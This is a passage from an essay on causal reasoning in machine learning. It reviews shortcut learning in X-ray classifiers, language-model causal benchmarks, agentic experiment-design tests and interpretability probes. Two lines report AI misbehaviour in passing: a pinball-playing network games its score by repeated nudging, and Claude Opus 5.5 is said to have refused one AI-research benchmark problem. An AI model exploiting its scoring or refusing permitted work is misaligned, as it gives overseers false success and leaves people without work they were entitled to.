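The more the pneumonia rates differed between the network's own hospitals, the better it did on images from those hospitals. When the rates were equal, it did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. The Indiana results are imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns was statistically significant for all four sets with unequal rates.

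During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained models on data with an even worse flaw: all the images of infected patients came from one source and all the others from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took images of infected patients from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the rest from 112,120 NIH images made before the pandemic. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

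DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left-right markers between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. This multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient's image and divided them by about 280 for the infected patient's image. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. The networks also relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish images too. Some of the networks' remaining performance on those images may therefore not have depended on signs of disease in the lungs.

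### Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

One remedy, as with the balanced sets, is to choose training data without the misleading pattern. Another is to penalise the model for using the pattern. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier that did not depend on the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the patient, front to back or back to front. A second network was trained to predict this direction from what the classifier computed, and the classifier was adjusted to make those predictions fail. The resulting classifier performed better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

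Both remedies require people to know which pattern is misleading and to have data in which that pattern and the disease do not always occur together. If every infected patient's image comes from one source and every other image from another, a network that cannot distinguish the sources cannot distinguish infected from uninfected patients in the training data either. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) similarly notes that shortcuts are hard to avoid when the collected data share a bias, such as similar backgrounds.

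### From these cases to all predictive models

These cases show that a model can predict accurately on new data from its training conditions without having learned the relevant causes. The claim in Argument A, that no model trained only to predict has any causal understanding, is much stronger. Researchers chose these examples because something had gone wrong, so the examples do not show how common such failures are. Even in the study by Zech and colleagues, networks did significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

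The cases are also evidence that training for prediction does not by itself explain the failures. Two classifiers learned from the same photographs, and only one relied on the source tag. Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network in the same way on all five sets, but the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost vanished when the pneumonia rates were equal. In Communications of the ACM's *Solving for Why*, Bareinboim blames most of AI's current bottlenecks on a "lack of causality capabilities". But balancing the data nearly closed this gap without giving the network a causal model, although the researchers used their own causal knowledge to decide what to balance.

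A shortcut can also rely on a causal relationship that holds only in the setting where the model was trained. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that learned to play a video game version of pinball. It moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then kept nudging the table so that the ball passed over the switch repeatedly. Nudging causes the score to rise in the game, but the strategy would fail on a real pinball machine, which stops play after a few strong nudges.

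A model that fails under one change may also have learned correlations that hold. The pneumonia model's predictions about asthma were wrong as a guide to treatment at home, but its predictions about very low blood pressure may have been right. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients. These networks altered the markers and the edges of the image, but they also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. Networks can therefore learn both real signs of disease and shortcuts from the same data.

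Premise A2, that the data contain only correlations, fits these medical records and images much better than it fits a language model's training text. Language models can also take shortcuts, such as answering a causal question based on its familiar wording, but measuring how much they do this requires different tests.

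## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Researchers test causal reasoning in language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The scores are hard to interpret because a model's training text may have included the questions or similar ones, a problem called contamination.

In two studies from 2023, language models did well on causal questions about familiar quantities but poorly on questions about abstract variables. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, gave GPT-4 the names of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier methods that worked from measurements, but it could also reproduce parts of the dataset from memory. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*,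 by Jin, Liu and colleagues, introduced Corr2Cause, a test in which remembered facts are no help. Each question lists correlations among variables known only by letters and asks whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen models did little better than guessing. Extra training on such questions raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

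GPT-4 therefore did well on the statement criterion (giving correct causal facts), while the models in the other study failed on inference (working out new conclusions). All these models are now several generations old.

### Questions about a passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on three kinds of causal question about the same text. The benchmark has 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. One passage describes a patient with a blocked coronary artery. The questions ask what caused the shortage of blood to the heart muscle, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if someone had found the blockage at the first screening. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%.

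| | Finding a cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

These models answered without worked examples. With examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro reached 77.5% on the counterfactual questions. Finding a cause that the text states or implies is close to ordinary reading comprehension, and even the small model did it well. The other two columns are better evidence of inference, and they show a much wider gap between models and people.

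To exclude memorised answers, Li and colleagues first showed three models each cause and effect without the passage. They kept a pair only if all three models answered that there was no causal link. This filter makes models unlikely to answer from memory, but it also selects links that models tend to reject. GPT-5 was one of the three, so it was later tested only on links it had already rejected. The gap between models and people may therefore be smaller on ordinary text.

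The mistakes also varied with the type of question. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, its most common error was to pick a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. On counterfactual questions, about half its errors were claims that the passage did not support. In a small follow-up experiment, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose by 4.6 points when the prompt repeated the relevant sentences. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in using the passage, not only in reasoning from it.

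METER appeared in April 2026. Companies have since released several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so METER's scores no longer measure the best systems.

### Open-ended what-if questions

Many real questions about causes have no answer key. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 of them in a benchmark, WhatIfBench. A typical one is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The models wrote free-form answers, and another model, GPT-5.4, gave each answer two marks. For the first, it broke the answer into claims and checked whether the text supported every causal link between them. For the second, it checked the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks, out of 100.

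GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect.

The marking model was instructed to be strict and to choose the lower of two marks when in doubt, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 does not mean that it got about a third of the questions wrong. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the model's marks and those of human judges, compared with 0.94 between the judges themselves. They report no scores for answers written by people, so the results cannot show whether people would do better. The check on causal links also covers only whether the answer supports them, so a coherent answer could score well and still be wrong about the world.

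Contamination is possible here too. The questions come from public websites, including Quora and the xkcd series "What If?", so a model may have been trained on other people's answers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are also newer than any of the models in this comparison.

### CLadder and its surface patterns

To avoid memorised answers, researchers can have a program write new questions. Jin and colleagues did this in CLadder, released in 2023, which covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Their program picks a story, a set of causal links and some probabilities, turns them into a yes-or-no question in English, and calculates the answer. A question might describe how age, a vaccine and recovery affect one another, give several probabilities, and ask whether vaccination would make recovery more likely. Early models scored slightly above chance. By 2026 the best scored above 90%, and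 other researchers had cited such results as evidence of causal reasoning.

In October, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) asked in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* whether the scores justify that conclusion. They generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and fitted a random forest, a simple model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features, such as the length of the question, which of two probabilities was larger, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. Without being given the causal links, it answered 87% of the questions correctly.

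The patterns come from the way CLadder builds its questions. A model can answer many questions about the effect of an action by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease", even if the question gives seven probabilities. For one type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation. A new set of questions has the same patterns, so a model that has seen old CLadder questions can do better on the new ones without having memorised any of them.

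Language models can also learn these patterns. Clarke and colleagues took four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64% and trained them on published CLadder questions. All four scored above 80% on the new questions after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The published questions are on many public websites, so they are probably in the training data of commercial models. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

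#### What happens when researchers delete parts of a question

In further tests, Clarke and colleagues removed information that a formal calculation would need. Deleting the description of the causal links, the background conditions, or both lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting probabilities lowered them more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance on questions that no longer contained enough information to calculate an answer.

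The researchers conclude that the models probably rely on shortcuts. The result for probabilities supports this, since part of each score cannot come from calculation. But this result does not prove that the models learned their shortcuts from CLadder, because sensible guesses about a familiar story can also score above chance.

The result for causal links is weaker evidence. About a quarter of the questions concern overall probabilities or correlations, which don't require a causal diagram. For some of the others, a person without the diagram might reasonably assume the simplest one that fits the numbers and get the same answer. A better test would give two versions of a question with the same probabilities but different causal links, and therefore different right answers.

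In another experiment, researchers removed one word or word fragment at a time from the questions. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong once they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, which a person would find equally difficult, it was right only 8% of the time. These results are good evidence that the model's answers depended on irrelevant details, but they may apply mainly to answers given without a reasoning stage. On questions of this type, GPT-5.2 scored 75% without such a stage and 99% with one.

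#### An attempt to confirm the result on another benchmark

A model that had learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar test from another source. Clarke and colleagues chose *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with invented names. In a simple case, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y. The question is whether Y would occur without X. Half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no".

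The commercial models in the comparison scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%.

| Test | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning stage | GPT-5.5 with reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, all questions | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| CLadder, yes-or-no counterfactuals without probabilities | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| CounterBench, one-word answers | 79.1% | 51.9% | 50.3% |

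The forest has no information about which event causes which, so its results don't show that it reasons better about causes. CounterBench must also contain surface patterns that predict its answers. The middle row supports this explanation, because the forest did no better than chance on the CLadder questions most like CounterBench.

GPT-5.5 answered 94% of the questions in the same row correctly, while the forest failed on them. This is evidence against the idea that the forest's shortcuts explain the language models' success. A language model could still have found subtler patterns. But the open models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, so what they learned carried over to some extent. If the same kind of exposure explained commercial models' CLadder scores, those models would probably beat chance on CounterBench too.

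The commercial models' failure on CounterBench may have more to do with the prompt than with their abilities. Clarke and colleagues asked them for one-word answers, which could explain the low scores of models without a reasoning stage. It is less clear why GPT-5.5, which had a reasoning stage, still scored 50.3%. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on CounterBench and report a score of 83.6%.

The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. If X causes V1, and so on up to Y, Y could still happen without X, since it might have other causes. The simple question above has a definite answer only if "causes" means that the effect never occurs without its cause. Chen and colleagues gave the two doctoral students who took part of the test practice examples and guidelines, which a model with a plain prompt doesn't get. The students scored 97.75%. A model that always answers "no" scores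 exactly 50%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories.

Guidance greatly improved older models' scores. Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt with worked examples that told models to list the causal links, infer what the observed facts imply, impose the imagined change, trace its consequences and check the result. This raised GPT-4o's score from 52.8% to 89.4%. The result is evidence of inference with help, because the model had to apply the method to new arrangements of up to nine events, but the prompt supplied that method. The same objection applies to the worked examples in *Causal Parrots*.

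So neither the high CLadder scores nor the low CounterBench scores are reliable measures of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping question generators private, or comparing language models with a simple model trained on the public questions. GPT-5.5's 94.7% on CLadder is 45 points above chance but only 8 points above the forest trained on those questions.

#### Training on generated causal problems

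Models trained on questions from a generator can also learn more than patterns specific to that generator. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Most of the variables had meaningless names. Running a program with a variable changed gives the correct answer to a question about that change, so the researchers could reward a model for right answers without collecting real experimental data.

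Models trained on these systems improved on unseen medical examples, on descriptions in ordinary language, and on other researchers' benchmarks. Shortcuts specific to the training programs would probably not help in all three cases. The models may have learned some patterns common to many benchmarks, but these results are better evidence of a general skill than a high score on more questions from the same source would be.

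### Finding causes by experiment

All the tests so far supply the relevant facts in words. Pearl proposed a harder test that starts from raw data and experiments, and *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is close to it.

Each task simulates a population governed by a hidden set of causal links. The variables have random strings as names, so a model cannot rely on prior knowledge, such as that smoking causes cancer. An agent, a language model that can take actions, has a fixed budget to spend on observations or experiments. Experiments use more of the budget, but they let the agent set some variables to chosen values and see what happens to the rest. The agent must then name the direct causes of one outcome and estimate their effects.

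The agent needs controlled experiments to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. A controlled experiment changes one variable and holds the others fixed. Suppose that raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and that raising B by 1 raises the outcome by 3. If the agent raises A by 1 and leaves B free, the outcome rises by 2 × 3 = 6. If it holds B fixed, the outcome does not change, which shows that A acts only through B. An uncontrolled experiment can also miss a direct cause. If A also had a direct effect of −6, the two effects would cancel when B was left free, and the outcome would not change.

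#### Reasoning from good and bad evidence

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, data on 15 hidden systems and the option to buy more. The model named exactly the right direct causes for 14 of the systems when the data came from controlled experiments, and for 9 when it came from uncontrolled experiments on the same systems. They conclude that the model usually reasons well from suitable evidence but does not detect when the evidence is unsuitable.

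Fifteen systems are too few to be sure of the difference. The strongest evidence for it would be five systems on which only the controlled data led to the right answer and none on which only the uncontrolled data did. Even if the type of data made no difference, one type or the other would do better on all five such systems with probability 1/16, or about 6%.

The 14 correct answers are more informative because the variable names gave no clues. The model must have worked out the causes from the data, which meets the inference criterion in this simple setting.

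#### Where the agents went wrong

Many agents did badly when left to design their own experiments. Liu and colleagues traced each mistake to a stage of the process. In 3,802 runs with linear effects, they attributed 94.4% of the mistakes to experimental design, most often because the agent had never experimented on the variable in question. In runs with nonlinear effects, they attributed 84.5% of the mistakes to experimental design.

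Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the great majority of the mistakes because the researchers used it for most of the linear runs, so the 94.4% describes that model more than language models in general. The count also ignored observations that the agents had bought. These tasks have no hidden relevant variables, so a suitable statistical analysis of observations can find the direct causes without any experiment. When the researchers credited agents with the conclusions they could have drawn from such data, the share of mistakes due to missing or inadequate evidence fell from 94% to 31%. In most of the other cases, the agent had enough data but had not analysed it properly.

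With 125 times as much money as the smallest budget, an agent's rate of exact answers in the linear tasks rose from 17% to 78%, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts. A written five-step procedure changed behaviour more. With the procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment in these tasks ran about three or four per attempt, and they found the exact set of causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases.

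GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the exact set of causes every time. The percentages for the models in this comparison are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model was given 15 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 82% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right, so the result shows that GPT-6 Astra is good at these tasks but not that it never fails.

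A short statistical program that tests every candidate with a controlled experiment also does very well, finding the exact causes in 296 of 300 trials at the standard budget. The tasks are thus easy for anyone who knows and applies the right method. GPT-6 Astra had to choose that method itself, although it had presumably read about it in training. Like the learner in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, it used a general procedure to find causes that were not in its training data.

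This comes close to passing the kind of test that Pearl doubted language models could pass. Real research is harder, because important causes may be hidden and nobody supplies a list of candidates. The record of what an agent did is also better evidence than its score, because an agent can give the right answer without testing the possible causes properly. The two weakest models in one comparison properly tested only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, but still gave exactly the right answer in 13% and 33% of cases.

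### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests a more realistic skill. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

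The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = (processor hours the expert needed) / (processor hours the model needed)

for reaching the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which means that it used experiments more efficiently than the best experts.

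The margin is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), mainly because there were only eight problems and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the problems. Contamination is less of a concern than with CLadder because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new problems and have kept them private.

An agent could do well at such problems by trial and error, without understanding why a change works. In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between a naive guess that the next score would equal the last one and the limit set by random variation. Because the models were predicting the effects of interventions, this is evidence that they have some ability to infer what a change will do.

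The other result is that a model can find good solutions quickly but be less careful than an expert about what caused an improvement. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Human experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 often combined several training runs in one experiment.

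The benchmark also makes progress unusually easy to see, because models can check their scores as they work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. None of the model or human submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the research literature.

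Models may be worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. These figures measure agreement with expert opinion, not whether the chosen proposals would have succeeded.

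### Results by criterion

| Criterion | Strongest evidence | Comparison | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | GPT-4 named the cause in 97% of pairs | Earlier statistical methods: about 84% | Some of the data was in GPT-4's training text |
| Inference | Gemini 3 Pro answered 77.5% of counterfactual questions by Li and colleagues with worked examples | People: 91.0% | The filter selected links that models found implausible |
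| Inference | GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on CLadder in tests by Clarke and colleagues | Random forest: 86.8% | Surface patterns, and probable exposure to CLadder |
| Action | GPT-6 Astra found all direct causes in tests by Liu and colleagues | Statistical script: 98.7% | Few tasks, with no hidden causes |
| Action | Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 in tests by Jaffe and Sherburn | Best human expert: 1 | Eight problems, and possible success by trial and error |

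The evidence for action is less likely to reflect recitation than the evidence for statement, because random names and unpublished problems give models little to recite. It also comes from the newest models. For inference, the results depend heavily on the prompt and on whether a model can reason before it answers.

These results count against using argument A to dismiss language models in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra both began by learning to predict text, but one rarely ran a controlled experiment unprompted and the other did so routinely, so how a model began its training is a poor guide to what it can do. The results do not directly refute the argument for systems trained only to predict, because developers also trained the leading models by reward.

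None of these tests addresses the structure criterion. They measure what a model writes and does, so they cannot show whether anything inside the model corresponds to the causes it names.

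## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network can give right answers through the wrong mechanism, as the horse classifier did when it relied on a source tag. Researchers therefore have to look inside a network to test the structure criterion.

### Probes and internal interventions

A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers fit to predict some quantity from these activations. To look for air pressure inside a storm-forecasting network, they would run the network on many past days, record the activations h at one layer, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

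w · h + b ≈ air pressure

They would then test this linear probe on data from other days. If it is accurate, the activations contain information about the pressure. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, can find information stored in a more complicated form, but the probe may do some of the computation itself. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network is a useful check.

Even an accurate probe shows only that activations correlate with pressure. The forecast may not depend on those activations, just as storms do not depend on the barometer needle. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that probes may be able to read several descriptions of the environment from the same activations but cannot show which one the network uses.

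An internal intervention tests whether the output depends on what the probe reads. Researchers leave the input alone, change the activations so that the probe reads low pressure instead of high, and let the network finish its forecast. This is the step from P(Y | X = x) to P(Y | do(X = x)), where X is now part of the network and Y is its output. A crude edit could change the output by disrupting the network, so the best evidence is a specific change in the output that the researchers predicted.

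### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Since a disc may change colour many times, a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was a list of squares, with no rules, colours or picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. After training on random games, the network's top prediction for new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a network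 after excluding all games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
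| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe can't easily read its colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that this kind of probe works even on a single-layer network.

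To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it, much as the person in the story of the crow rearranged the seeds. They picked one square and changed the activations x, in small steps, until the probe read an altered board B′ that differed only on that square:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L is the difference between that reading and B′, and α is the step size. The rule resembles the one for training, but it changes the activations during one prediction rather than the parameters. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers also receive information from activations that the edit did not change.

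The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The average fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them.

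*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the board representation has a causal role in the network's predictions. The evidence is strong because the probe contained no information about which moves are legal, yet using it to edit the represented board led the network to predict moves that were legal on the edited board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello. But a network that uses these features to predict moves may not use them for anything else. Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 labelled examples. They then checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network that had already learned to predict Othello moves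 scored 0.703, and one without that earlier training scored 0.708.

They also trained a network to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same set of legal moves as the real one. A network trained to predict moves may therefore keep only the information about the board that it needs to predict them.

### Street maps with impossible streets

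In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the directions so far, such as "north, east", and learned to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one from random routes. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and probes could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' activations.

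Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has an internal map of the board. Suppose Connect Four were played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid was full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns would seldom be full.

The researchers therefore compared pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the network should allow it only after the route that ends there.

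They also tested the network with detours, replacing some of its turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still produced a valid route to the destination. Without detours, at least 96% of the routes were valid.

| Training routes | Probe reads the right intersection | Same place: passes | Different places: finds the distinguishing continuations | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced |
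|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The probe's success was misleading for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Their activations contained the car's location, but the networks could not use it to find a new route after someone else chose a turn.

Vafa and colleagues drew a map to fit the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. The map included streets with impossible directions and streets that passed over others. When they added random errors to routes from the true map at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

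Yet this network performed well with detours. The test with pairs of routes is also strict, because a network fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route but not the other. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the same network scored 100%. Its map therefore seems to be partly wrong but good enough for most detours.

The two versions of Othello-GPT performed very differently on the same tests. When two openings led to the same board, the version trained on random games allowed the same continuations in 98% of cases, while the version trained on championship games did so in almost none. After the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, 97% of the first version's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

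Random moves may teach a network more because they resemble a randomised experiment. Each turn in a shortest route depends on the destination, so shortest-route data seldom include what happens after an unusual turn, while random routes often do. The random datasets were also larger, which could explain part of the difference. But the network trained on routes with simulated traffic was just as large as the one trained on random routes and had 31 million examples, and it still failed on detours.

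A different training objective may also help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several steps ahead. This made their internal states more similar when different routes led to the same place, but it also encouraged false connections. In a toy example, every training route was either A → C → E or B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data. To counter this, the researchers also trained each network to predict its own later internal states, and report that this made it more robust on the Manhattan routes.

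### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did with his ellipses, had also learned Newton's law of force. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Its other force predictions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the predicted forces. Newton's law is

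F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

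A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so positions alone do not reveal the force on it, but this cannot explain all the results. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses, and again found a nonsensical law. These tests measure how a network learns a new task from limited examples, so they do not prove that its activations contain no information about force.

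*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received positions. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and initially treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated symbols. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained smaller networks directly on the coordinates, added noise to the past positions to make predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each network received.

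| Past positions available | R² of probes for force | R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a long history seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and it predicted more accurately than the one given a short history. If a passing object knocked a planet off course, a rule based on force could continue from the planet's new position and speed, but an ellipse fitted to the old positions would be wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn the force law would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

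Their evidence for an internal force law comes only from probes, and in this case there is a simple alternative explanation. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion approximately follows

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + (Δt)² × force per unit mass

A linear probe can therefore read the force from any network whose activations contain all three positions, even if the network never uses the force to make its prediction. A better test would be to edit the force inside the network and check whether the predicted position moves by the right amount.

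### Tracing a language model's steps

Games and orbits have known rules, which tell researchers what to look for. In a language model, they first have to find out which concepts its activations represent. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for this:

1. Researchers fit a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It consists of "features", of which only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas.
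2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and keep only the most important connections.
3. They label the remaining features, group similar ones and draw a diagram of the steps.
4. They test the diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

The last step is necessary because the replacement may produce the same output by a different mechanism.

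Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It could have memorised this answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The diagram showed the two steps and also a more direct path to "Austin".

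The interventions confirmed that the intermediate step affected the answer. Suppressing the features for Dallas led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital led it to answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model also sometimes planned ahead, although the researchers had set out to show that it did not. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the second line, then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

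These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams captured only a small part of the mechanism. The method may miss steps that exist, so this fraction does not measure how often the model reasons in steps. For a smaller test model, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The method also does not explain why the model moves information from one word to another. Anthropic says that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

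The experiments establish what causes what inside the model, and they show that it combines facts. They don't show that it represents causes in the outside world, because the relation between Texas and its capital, Austin, is not causal. A closer test of causal understanding would trace how the model answers a question about air pressure and storms, change its internal state for pressure, and compare the new answer with what a real change in pressure would do.

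### States, changes and interventions

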